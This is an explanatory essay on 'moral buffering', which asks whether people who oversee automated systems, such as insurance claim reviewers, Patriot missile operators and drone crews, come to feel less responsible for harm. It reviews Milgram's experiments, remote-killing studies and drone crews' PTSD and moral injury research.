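# Moral buffering and the loss of felt responsibility in people who oversee automated systems

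## The overseer's job and the kinds of responsibility

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches what the system does and steps in when it goes wrong. It is also meant to ensure that somebody answers for the result. Insurers, hospitals, factories and armies rely on such overseers, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for high-risk AI systems. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have suspected that people who supervise through a screen may stop feeling responsible for the outcomes and then stop looking closely. The engineer Mary Cummings named part of this problem in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), where she used "moral buffer" for an interface or process that lets people distance themselves morally from what they do.

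Suppose a doctor asks a health insurer to pay for a scan, and software compares the request with the coverage rules and recommends a denial. A reviewer at the insurer sees the recommendation, a one-line reason, a link to the patient's file and a button marked "approve". She can press the button to send the denial, or open the file and override the software if she disagrees. Insurers already use similar software. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, mostly to judge whether care is necessary and whether to approve coverage in advance.

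The reviewer is an overseer, a person whose job is to monitor, approve or override what an automated system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, argues that an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to see when something is wrong and has enough influence to change it.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Before the software arrived, someone like the reviewer did the whole task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided such work into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function fully, partly or not at all. If the insurer had automated only the acquiring of information, the reviewer would receive an organised file and make up her own mind. But the software also analyses the information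 and chooses the denial, so she receives a conclusion and her job is to judge it.

Thomas Sheridan, one of the three authors, called this way of working supervisory control, in which a human supervises a machine that runs the process from moment to moment. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises his account of the supervisor's five functions, which are to plan the task, teach the machine what to do, monitor it, intervene when necessary and learn from the result. The claims reviewer only monitors and intervenes. Managers chose the coverage rules, engineers configured the software, and if anyone studies its mistakes afterwards, it is probably someone else. Baum and colleagues single out monitoring as the function that people find hardest to perform well over time.

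The way the insurer has set up the button determines what happens if she does nothing. If a denial needs her approval, she is a human "in the loop", and any denial she doesn't get to is not sent. The insurer could instead send every denial after an hour unless she stops it. She would then have a veto, which engineers call being "on the loop", and if she did nothing, the machine's denials would go out, including the mistaken ones.

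The usefulness of a veto is limited by the time and information the overseer has. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings recounts that its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with confusing displays and too little training. In a sense they had the power to stop the launch, but it is unclear whether they could have used it well.

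Approval requires a decision every time, and people tire of that, which weakens what looks like the stronger safeguard. The problem is acute with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long strings of actions on a user's behalf. Baum and colleagues point out that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users who face dozens of approval prompts sometimes tune them out, so the company's coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can still interrupt later.

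Users also shift from approval towards veto on their own. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage data in which new users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. The rise in interruptions is consistent with that, since people who had simply stopped paying attention should interrupt less. The figures don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

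### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the denial was a mistake, and the patient goes months without a scan that would have found a tumour. Whether the reviewer is responsible depends on the sense of the word, and much confusion about oversight comes from mixing up its senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses four senses from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: role, causal, moral and legal. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about military human-machine teams, presents similar categories as everyday questions, such as whose duty it was to do something and who is liable.

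Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. The reviewer's role is to check denials before they go out, and she has that duty before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be practically achievable for the person who holds it. They give the example of a driver who is expected to take over instantly from a self-driving car, which is unrealistic even if the manual states the requirement clearly.

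Causal responsibility concerns what brought the outcome about. On Porter and colleagues' broad test, a person is a cause if her conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Every denial requires the reviewer's click, so on this test she is a cause of every one. A notion with degrees is more useful for studying overseers. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) treats causal responsibility as the human's actual contribution to the outcome, or how much difference her choices made. A reviewer who confirms whatever appears on the screen has made hardly any difference, although she clicked each time.

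Moral responsibility requires more than causation. According to Porter and colleagues, the reviewer must also have been able, in practice, to choose otherwise and been in a position to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a guest who breaks a Ming vase because a running child has knocked him into it. The guest helped to cause the breakage, but nobody should blame him for it.

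Legal responsibility, or liability, has its own rules. It often matches moral fault, but either can exist without the other. In England a man can be guilty of being drunk in a highway even if police officers carried him there. Someone who carelessly breaks the vase is morally at fault but may have committed no crime, because criminal damage requires intention or recklessness. A patient who sued the reviewer for negligence would have to show that the reviewer owed her a duty of care, that she breached it and that the breach caused the harm.

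In research on overseers, accountability means having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can respond to it, though Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly to mean deserving blame. In the broader sense, a person can be accountable and blameless. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a driver who hits a parked car. The owner can immediately demand an explanation, and the explanation that a boy ran into the road may clear the driver entirely. The reviewer is accountable if her supervisor or the patient's doctor can ask why she confirmed a denial and act on her answer. If nobody ever asks, she has a formal duty but very little accountability.

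Felt responsibility is how far the overseer believes she must answer for the outcome. Researchers usually measure it by asking people. The other kinds of responsibility describe her position, and none of them guarantees that she feels responsible.

### Duty without control, control without the feeling

An overseer can hold the role without having control over the outcome. Douer and Meyer describe several ways this happens, all of which could apply to the reviewer. She may lack authority, for instance because company policy lets her override a denial only with a manager's signature. Engineers call this a responsibility-authority double bind. She may have authority but see only a score, with no way to tell how the software reached it. Or she may be free to override any decision but have almost no effect on the results, because the software is better at the task than she is.

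Douer (2019) found something close to that last case in a dairy factory. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* analysed a common fault that the plant's control-room staff had to deal with. The automation was so much more capable than the worker that the best possible operator would have followed its indications every time, so the worker's calculated causal responsibility was zero. The managers Douer asked assigned the worker far more. This was one fault in one factory, and the zero assumes an ideal operator who uses the automation perfectly. Still, the managers could easily have blamed a real person for justifiably trusting the automation. Gaube and colleagues warn more broadly that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and gives everyone else an illusion of human control.

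Moral buffering is interesting because of the opposite case, in which the reviewer has the file, twenty minutes and full authority to override. She presses "approve" on the system's denial anyway, and if the patient's doctor rang to complain, she would sincerely reply that the system had denied the scan. She still has the same role, control and causal responsibility, and quite possibly the same moral and legal responsibility, but she doesn't feel responsible. Sheridan raised this concern as early as 1983, in a passage that Cummings quotes, writing that users "may feel that the machine is in complete control" and disclaim accountability for errors.

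### The suspected chain

The worry about overseers is a causal claim with three links: distance and automation lower felt responsibility, lower felt responsibility reduces effort, and reduced effort lets through errors that the overseer would otherwise have caught. Cummings argued for the first link when she wrote that operators may give up their sense of responsibility because they perceive the automation to be in charge. Each link needs its own evidence, but because the whole account is plausible, people readily take evidence for one link as evidence for all three.

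To show that automation lowers felt responsibility, researchers have to vary the automation and measure the feeling, ideally while keeping the person's real control the same. Measuring the feeling is difficult because a reviewer whose employer asks whether she feels responsible for her decisions knows she is expected to say yes.

Whether a weaker feeling of responsibility then reduces effort is a question about behaviour, such as whether the reviewer opens the file, how long she spends on it, and whether she looks for evidence against the recommendation. Effort can fall even when the feeling doesn't weaken. A conscientious reviewer will skim if she has a quota of sixty files an hour or has learned that the software is nearly always right. She may also keep up her effort after the feeling fades if someone audits her work.

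Reduced effort does damage only when there are errors that the file would have revealed. Testing this requires cases in which the researcher already knows the right answer. An approval rate of 98% is close to useless as evidence, because reviewers may have agreed with the software after checking that it was right or without looking. Missed errors don't prove that the earlier links hold either, because even a reviewer who cares a great deal about her patients could show automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation without using available contrary information.

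Little research follows the whole chain through a real workplace, though such research would settle a lot. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that the literature is divided between controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument, and that work on how people actually oversee AI is just beginning. Most of the evidence therefore covers one link at a time, and we have to infer how the links connect.

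### When feeling less responsible is correct

If a good study finds that reviewers feel less responsible after software is introduced, that could be a moral failure or an accurate perception. The drop in felt responsibility is warranted if the reviewer has less control over the outcome than before, and unwarranted if she has as much control but no longer feels it.

The two call for different remedies. A reviewer with ten seconds per case and no access to the file is right to feel that the denials are mostly not her doing. Making her feel guiltier would not help patients. She needs more time and the file. Otherwise, the insurer should stop pretending that she is a safeguard and assign the duty to someone who can perform it. For the reviewer with twenty minutes and full authority, the remedy is to restore her sense of responsibility and fix whatever in the interface or the office has weakened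 it.

People seem able to track their real contribution, at least in simple settings. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had participants sort items with help from classification systems of varying quality. Their ratings of their own responsibility rose and fell with their measured contribution, so at least some of the loss of felt responsibility around capable machines seems warranted. However, this was a laboratory task in which mistakes harmed no one, and judging how much one contributed is less emotional than feeling answerable for harm.

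It can also be hard to tell whether a loss of felt responsibility is warranted, because a reviewer can reduce her own causal contribution. If she stops opening files, her clicks only repeat the software's choices. If she then reports feeling that she makes no difference, she is correct, but she brought this about herself. Her feeling should be judged against the control she could have exercised, including the files she had time to read and the denials she could have overturned. Even a reviewer who had no such control still holds her role, and arguably has a duty to tell someone that she cannot carry it out.

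## How an interface can distance people from the harm they cause

A reviewer who stops opening files sees very little of the patients whose scans she denies. Cummings argued that working through a screen can weaken people's sense of responsibility even when they keep full authority over the decision. She wrote mainly about weapons but meant the argument to cover medical devices, emergency response and any other system through which people can harm others.

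### Cummings's argument

Cummings starts with physical distance, which she expected to diminish people's sense of accountability. By 2006 the US military had missiles that it could fire from over 1,000 miles away, and it was developing ones that an operator could redirect to a new target within minutes. Older missiles needed months of planning, and nobody could redirect them after launch. Cummings worried that commanders would make these faster decisions with less care.

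Cummings relies on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, for her account of emotional distance. Grossman thinks people find it easier to kill those they regard as racially, culturally or morally inferior, and those they see only through a device such as a video screen or a thermal sight. He called killing through such devices "Nintendo warfare". Cummings accepts that soldiers, doctors and police officers need some emotional distance to do their jobs, but she objects to technology that makes killing more palatable.

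How people perceive the computer also matters. When a system's advice has usually been right, they may come to regard it as a legitimate authority that they ought to obey. They may even treat it as an agent with a will of its own. Cummings thought this was most likely when automation does a great deal without requiring approval and gives its operators little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, have asked "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers. An operator who sees the computer this way could hold it responsible for harm, but whether people actually do so needs separate evidence.

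In Cummings's account, distance and deference to a computer together create a moral buffer, even when the operator isn't callous. But either can occur without the other. A reviewer could treat her software as an authority while the patient sat in the next room, and a bomber crew in 1944 was far from its victims but had no computer to defer to. Evidence about one is therefore of little use for understanding the other.

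### Buffers and moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura had already described how ordinary people manage to do harmful things. People usually hold back from causing harm because they would condemn themselves afterwards, and Bandura called the ways they switch off that self-blame "moral disengagement". They can give the act a nicer name or a worthy purpose, play down their own part in it, ignore or minimise the harm, or decide that the victim deserved it or hardly counts as a person. The claims reviewer could call a denial a "utilisation decision", say that the system made it, and tell herself that the patient can always appeal.

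Cummings distinguishes moral buffers from Bandura's moral disengagement, though she considers the two related. Moral disengagement happens in a person's mind, while a moral buffer is part of the interface or the recommendation and makes it less clear who did what. A buffer can then enable disengagement. In the insurer's office, the recommendation would be the buffer, and a reviewer who said "the system denied it" would be disengaging. Two reviewers could see the same recommendation and only one of them might use it as an excuse.

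Cummings doesn't always separate moral buffering from moral disengagement. She calls the military phrase "distant punishment" a form of moral buffering, although euphemism is one of Bandura's standard examples of disengagement. The distinction is still useful because designers control what is on the screen but have no direct control over how reviewers justify their actions to themselves. It also affects how to interpret experiments. If people do more harm with a certain display, they may be excusing themselves, or the display may have given them less information about the harm.

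### The dog, the APACHE score and the Patriot

Cummings gives the example of a tool for planning missile strikes whose help feature appears as a happy, cute dog. The planner has millions of dollars' worth of weapons available, and the strikes will kill people. Cummings suggests that such a cheerful graphic could make the planner feel more detached from these facts. She considers the argument that a friendly dog might relieve stress, but responds that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to do it. She does not report that the dog changed how any planner felt or acted.

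Cummings's medical example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. It predicts well for groups of patients, but not necessarily for an individual. Its designers recommended it only as an aid to the decision to end life support. Cummings fears that overworked staff who have seen the score prove right many times will begin to follow it by default. In her hypothetical case, a doctor could then tell herself that the computer had made the decision.

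The Patriot missile shootdowns happened in 2003, although Cummings's paper places them in 2004. They fit her idea less well than her other examples. The operators had ten seconds to veto a launch, and they had poor displays and too little training, so even people who felt entirely responsible could have failed. Cummings says that questions of responsibility underlie the usability problems, but she offers no evidence of what the operators felt. If they felt that the launches were mostly outside their control, they were partly right.

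These cases show what a moral buffer might look like. To test whether one exists, researchers would have to vary the display or the recommendation and compare what people felt and did. Cummings turns to the psychologist Stanley Milgram for that kind of evidence.

### Milgram's four distances

In 1961 and 1962, Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were taking part in a study of learning. An experimenter ordered each volunteer, the "teacher", to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted volunteers as obedient if they continued to 450 volts.

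Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when he was out of contact. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) used Milgram's original data sheets in *Meta-Milgram*, and their figures show which results she combined.

| Where the learner was | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In the next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
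| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the teacher holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The 70% refusal rate comes from the bottom row, where participants had to hold the man's hand in place as well as look at him. When he only sat in the same room, 60% refused. His presence still had a large effect, but a smaller one than Cummings's comparison suggests. Holding someone down may matter for reasons unrelated to sight. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) treats it as well established that people judge a harm differently when they inflict it with direct personal force.

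The top two rows are more surprising, because hearing the learner cry out through the wall changed the result by only one person out of 40. Obedience dropped when the learner was in the room, where the teacher could see him, hear him clearly and perhaps expect to meet his eye. One of Milgram's explanations was that a teacher who can't see the learner knows only in the abstract that he may be suffering. The experiment can't confirm this, because the learner became visible and moved closer in the same condition.

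Haslam and colleagues also combined data from 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, to see which features predicted obedience after controlling for the others. The learner's closeness still predicted it, but the results fit poorly with Cummings's claim about legitimate authority. When a supposed fellow volunteer took over from the scientist, 38% of participants obeyed, compared with 44% in the other conditions, a difference that could be due to chance. Obedience to the fellow volunteer was higher after controlling for the other features, though Haslam and colleagues warn that this result may be unreliable. Explicit orders mattered far more. When participants could choose the shock level, only one of 40 went to the maximum. If this carries over to software, a screen that displays "deny" could have more influence than one that displays a risk score, however much the reviewer respects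 the system behind it.

It is doubtful how much of Milgram's findings carries over to machines, because his experimenter was a person, and participants had to defy him to his face. Obedience was lower when he left the room. In 2024 Dolinski and Grzyb reported an experiment that varied whether the experimenter and the learner were in the room with the participant, with 40 people in each of the four arrangements. Obedience increased when the experimenter was present and decreased when the learner was. They see the participant as caught between hurting the learner and upsetting the experimenter. A claims system can't be upset when someone overrides it, so Milgram's results may exaggerate how strongly a machine would influence people. Milgram's own theory was that people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes, which is close to what Cummings says about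 computers. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) describes that theory as increasingly unconvincing.

One of the less famous conditions in Milgram's obedience experiments resembles an overseer's job. The participant read out the words while another teacher, secretly an actor, gave the shocks. Thirty-seven of 40 participants stayed to the end, compared with 25 of 40 when they pressed the switch themselves. People also generally judge indirect harm more leniently, a finding that Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) replicated in Hong Kong and the United States. Some of the difference in Milgram's results could reflect an accurate sense of a smaller part in the outcome, since participants who only read out words did less than those who gave the shocks. However, they could still have refused to go on.

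I treat all of these numbers with some caution because each condition had only 20 or 40 people, many participants doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script. I put the most weight on the effect of the learner's presence, since Dolinski and Grzyb replicated it.

### Grossman's claim about killing

Grossman argued in *On Killing* (1995) that soldiers' resistance to killing falls steadily as they get further from the enemy. On his scale, resistance is very high in hand-to-hand fighting, lower with knives, pistols and rifles in turn, and lowest for bombers and artillery. Cummings also cites Grossman's report that soldiers have often refused to kill at close quarters but have almost never refused to fire from far away.

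Grossman's case for a deep resistance to killing rests partly on US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim, made after the Second World War, that no more than about a quarter of American riflemen had fired at the enemy in combat. Historians now doubt that figure. In 1988 Roger Spiller argued that Marshall had probably never collected the data systematically. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't compare riflemen at different distances, so it can't show that resistance decreases with distance.

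The pattern of refusals may have other explanations. A soldier who won't charge with a bayonet may be afraid of dying, whereas an artillery crew is usually safer and works as a team whose members would notice a refusal. Grossman may still be right, but it is hard to separate a reluctance to kill from these other pressures using battlefield history.

Experiments give better support to his view that people more readily harm those they see as less than human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, found this when the harm served a further goal, but not when people thought it was morally right. A 2024 replication succeeded. The harm an overseer causes usually serves a further goal, but the finding applies to interfaces only if a screen makes people seem less human.

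### Killing ladybirds by video link

In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues published what they described as the first experimental evidence that remoteness increases killing. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, the researchers gave 317 students ten ladybirds each, in clear capsules, and a machine that supposedly ground the insects up. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died. The students were told to kill at least two, to give the machine a fair test, and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room, watching and listening over a video link.

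Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than students who used the video link. Half of the remote group believed the machine was on the other side of the country and half believed it was closer, but this made no significant difference. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance.

This study comes closer to testing Cummings's idea than Milgram's studies do, because nobody ordered the students to kill more than two and the remote group could still see the victims. Its obvious weakness is that students may have found it easier to suspect a trick, or to treat the task as a game, when the grinding happened on a screen. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) adds that students who killed more reported fewer negative emotions. Killing may have become easier as they went on, or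 the students who minded least may simply have killed the most. There doesn't seem to be a published replication, and people may feel very differently about harming a patient than about harming a ladybird.

*Making Decisions From a Distance* (Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish, 2015) found that talking by video instead of face to face had no overall effect on the medical advice people gave. The 46 people in the analysis advised a young woman who was secretly working with the researchers. She asked, for example, whether to choose a painful treatment that would almost certainly work or a painless one after which her condition might return.

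Video did seem to affect people who define themselves largely through their relationships. Among them, 91% recommended the painful treatment by video, compared with 44% in person. But the subgroup was small, and the painful treatment was also the more effective one, so recommending it was hardly a sign of cruelty. More importantly, people on video felt just as accountable for their advice, did not rate the woman as less human, and said they had put slightly more effort into evaluating her situation. The review *Socializing While Alone* concludes that screens mostly make contact less engaging, but they can do so without making people feel less responsible or try less hard.

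### Miles, faces and cartoon dogs

Physical distance itself seems to contribute little. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (2013), Nagel and Waldmann point out that people near us also tend to belong to our group, to be easier to help and to be known to us more directly. In five experiments that separated these factors, distance alone did not change how obliged people felt to help a stranger. The experiments concerned helping, so they don't settle whether distance matters when people cause harm, but they agree with Rutchick's finding that a machine across the country was no easier to use than a closer one.

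In *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026) asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save five in imagined scenarios. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports that in the second of their two studies, 46 participants had the same lever to pull each time, and the researchers changed only how far away the victim looked. Participants were more willing to sacrifice a victim who looked further away, although small differences in distance had no meaningful effect. But a person who looks further away is also harder to see, so visibility may explain the result as much as distance does.

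What people can see and know about the victim probably matters more. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), 34 people gave shocks to a computer-generated woman they all knew was unreal. All 11 people who received her answers only as text gave every shock, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see and hear her. With groups this small, that gap could be due to chance. But 12 of the 23 said afterwards that they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. The text version is a lot like the claims reviewer's screen. However, the woman protested only when she was visible, so the people reading text also didn't know that she objected.

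What people know about a victim can affect their judgment even when their distance from the victim stays the same. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,204 people, who were asked whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many approved when nobody knew who the bystander was. Some of them may have reasoned that an unknown person near an enemy target could be another enemy, which is not obviously a moral failure. A summary screen that omits a patient's age and symptoms creates the same kind of uncertainty, though the reviewer can resolve it by opening the file. Cameras can also make a distant victim visible, so drone crews are an important test outside the laboratory.

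Researchers have hardly tested the part of Cummings's argument about playful displays. She cites no experiment on them, and the studies of distance or sight can't substitute for one, because a cartoon dog hides nothing about the victim. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by giving two groups of planners the same tool and targets, with the dog on one group's screens and a plain question mark on the other's, and comparing how long they deliberate, what they choose and how responsible they feel. The dog might make planners more careless. It might also calm them enough to think more carefully, or they might stop noticing it after a day.

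## Detachment and moral injury among drone crews

The crew of an armed drone may work from a base in Nevada, thousands of miles from the people they kill, yet they can see those people far better than a bomber crew in 1944 could see anyone on the ground. Most of the research covers American and British crews of two drones, the Predator and the Reaper. A crew normally has a pilot, a sensor operator who controls the camera and guides the missile, and an intelligence coordinator. If physical distance were enough to weaken people's sense of responsibility, these crews should have felt less responsible for the killing.

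### Two predictions about killing by video

Critics of armed drones predicted that crews would kill as if they were playing a video game. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer, gives several examples in *Distance in War* (2015). In 2010 Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote of "cubicle warriors" who aim at blips on a screen without being fully aware that they are people. Laurie Calhoun worried that the military was training crews to kill like sociopaths, with no feelings for their victims. If these writers were right, crews would rarely question an order to strike and would feel little afterwards.

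Others expected the camera to have the opposite effect. In 2017 Blair and House, a Predator pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, used "cognitive combat intimacy" to describe the attachment a crew can form to a target. They thought it depended on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew watches. Peter Lee writes in *The Distance Paradox* (2018) that over the twentieth century, aircrews flew higher and saw less of the people they killed. Reaper crews are further away than any of them, but at full zoom their view is similar to that of a First World War pilot about 100 yards from his target. If crews' reactions depend on closeness on the screen, they should be stronger after sharper video and longer watching.

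### Watching, striking and staying

A Reaper crew may watch one man for weeks before a strike. A pilot told Lee that the crew learn when the man eats and when he drives to the mosque, and see him playing with his children. After the strike, the drone stays overhead, and the crew see his wife and children react when someone brings them the body. Few conventional aircraft can stay in the air long enough for their crews to see this.

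In July 2016 Lee sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile towards an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half-minute the missile was in the air, then said his heart was beating out of his chest. Almost all the crew members in Lee's study described adrenaline surges around a strike, though for some these weakened over time. One very experienced man said he felt "absolutely cold" and that his heart rate barely moved.

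Some of the distress among drone crews comes from watching violence that they have no part in. A British sensor operator told Lee that 18 hours after getting home from a three-day school trip with children, he was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it. The Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* quotes Tanner Yackley, a former American sensor operator, who found the aftermath of strikes difficult but was more troubled by what people on the ground did to each other.

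Campo's study is the most direct test of the video-game prediction. He interviewed 111 American crew members who had killed people with a drone. Nearly three-quarters reported an emotional reaction to their first kill, and 94% reported some effect on their emotions, thinking or social lives. They all rejected the comparison with video games, but their rejection is weak evidence because the comparison belittles their work and Campo was a fellow drone officer.

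The crews' actions are better evidence than their opinions of the comparison. Twenty-two crew members described being told to carry out a strike and holding back because something didn't feel right. In every case they tried to find out more, then recommended or demanded a different course of action. They were convinced that obeying at once would almost certainly have harmed civilians or caused other unintended damage. About 4% of those interviewed had taken steps to avoid killing at all, and half of them hid this from their superiors.

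These crew members were doing what an overseer is supposed to do, which is hard to explain if the video-game prediction is right. But we can't tell from the stories how often crews hold back when they should. A crew that missed a warning sign and struck the wrong person might never have known there was a decision to question. The stories also depend on the crews' own view of what would have happened.

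Some evidence also goes against the prediction about closeness. In the longer thesis behind his article, Campo found that crews who had tracked a target for an extended period reacted much like crews who hadn't, and that high-definition video made no detectable difference. In another set of interviews, with 74 American crew members, neither familiarity with the target nor high-definition video was associated with a higher risk of a negative reaction. People who had seen civilian casualties were about twice as likely to report one, and seeing unintended damage to things other than people raised the likelihood by almost as much.

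Campo found the highest rates of reaction when friendly troops were in danger or when a strike caused, or nearly caused, unintended damage. The crews had often never met the troops they were protecting. Perhaps they reacted most to the outcomes they thought were theirs to prevent, regardless of how long they had been watching. Even the shorter periods of watching and the older cameras may also have given them enough detail to see the target as a person, so that longer watching or newer cameras added little.

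### What the PTSD figures can and can't show

Researchers have mostly studied drone crews' mental health by counting cases of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it, and may feel numb or constantly on edge.

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed US Air Force drone operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014). Nelson, Wilson and Kurina used Army medical and personnel records for *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (2022). *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* reports a British survey. Wallace and Costello's *Eye in the sky* (2017) summarises two other American comparisons, Otto and Webber's study of pilots and Prince and colleagues' study of intelligence analysts. *Drone Personnel* (2017) gives the number of drone pilots in Otto and Webber's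 study.

| Group | How researchers identified PTSD | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,084 US Air Force drone operators | Anonymous online symptom checklist | None | 4.3% met the symptom criteria |
| 709 US Air Force drone pilots | Diagnoses in medical records, 2003–2011 | Pilots of crewed aircraft | Three cases among drone pilots and 20 in the comparison group; similar rates |
| 2,856 enlisted US Army drone operators | Diagnoses in medical records, 2012–2014 | 675,692 other enlisted soldiers | 3.3% of drone operators, 6.9% of the others |
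| UK drone operators | Mental health questionnaires | Other groups in the UK military | No probable cases, but 30% had milder symptoms |
| US Air Force intelligence analysts | Anonymous online survey | Other staff in the same units | 2.5% of analysts, 2% of the others |

The 4.3% in the Air Force survey is 47 people. The checklist asked respondents how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. To meet the criteria, they had to report at least moderate levels of one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance or numbness, and two of being on edge. Only 17 people, or 1.6%, reached the total score that researchers often use to identify a high risk of PTSD. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, report nearly the same percentage from what appears to be the same survey.

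Chappelle and colleagues point out that 4.3% is below the 10–18% found among troops returning from deployment. But those troops had often been in physical danger, so the comparison is weak evidence about how people react to killing. The researchers also had no comparison group of their own and didn't ask which traumatic events people had experienced. About a quarter of respondents had deployed to combat before joining a drone unit. Only 49% of operators responded, and the rest could have had more symptoms or fewer.

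An Air Force survey from 2010 had a comparison group. According to Chappelle and colleagues, 5% of its 670 drone operators were at high risk of PTSD, compared with 2% of non-combatant airmen at the same installation. *Drone Personnel* instead describes the comparison group as 751 pilots of crewed aircraft, of whom 1% were at high risk. The first description is more likely to be right, since two of its authors had run the survey. If so, drone operators had somewhat more symptoms than non-combatant colleagues, but the comparison doesn't show whether they had fewer than people who killed from closer range.

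Otto and Webber compared drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft, which is a more relevant comparison. A mental health problem appeared in the records of 8.2% of the drone pilots and 6% of the others, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. Three cases of PTSD are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Medical records also miss anyone who avoids doctors, and Wallace and Costello note that aircrew are known for this because they fear being grounded.

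The Army figures seem to favour the idea that remote work protects people. After Nelson and colleagues adjusted for age, time since deployment and other factors, drone operators had a 34% lower rate of new PTSD diagnoses. Nelson and colleagues suggest that repeated remote exposure may have dulled operators' reactions, but also that the Army may have selected resilient people, that resilient people may have chosen the job, or that operators may have hidden their symptoms to keep working. The comparison group also included soldiers who had fought on the ground. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the rate among the Army's drone operators at 8.2%, but Nelson and colleagues' own figure is 3.3%. Xue, Sun and colleagues may have confused that figure with Otto and Webber's figure for all mental health problems.

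Even perfect figures on PTSD wouldn't show whether crews feel responsible. A pilot may believe a strike was his doing, think it was right and sleep well, while another may develop PTSD after watching a murder he couldn't have prevented. Tiredness also affects the results. In the Air Force survey, operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were over twice as likely to meet the symptom criteria. Operators named staff shortages, extra duties, changing shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress, and none listed combat. British operators also complained most about the timing of their work and shift patterns. Although none of them had probable PTSD, 70% said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning.

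### Guilt and moral injury

Moral injury is lasting distress, often guilt or shame, after someone has done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates their moral beliefs. It overlaps with PTSD, and psychologists still disagree about how to define it. In 2017, Wallace and Costello found no relevant research on moral injury in drone operators.

Lee has since described cases from interviews with 66 current and former members of Britain's Reaper squadrons and 24 partners. Jamie, an intelligence coordinator, took part in a strike on a Taliban vehicle full of explosives. The crew had the necessary approvals and acted on the best intelligence available, but the strike killed several civilians. The crew then watched for hours as people removed the bodies. Jamie had joined to protect people, and he asked himself how his first strike had become a nightmare. He told Lee that you never want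 to forget such a thing.

Jake, a sensor operator, once had to decide which of two men to kill because a single missile couldn't hit both. He wondered what right he had to choose which one would live to have children and grandchildren. Jake became less sensitive to killing, and he later said that he hated both having killed people and the fact that "I seem to be able to live with it now."

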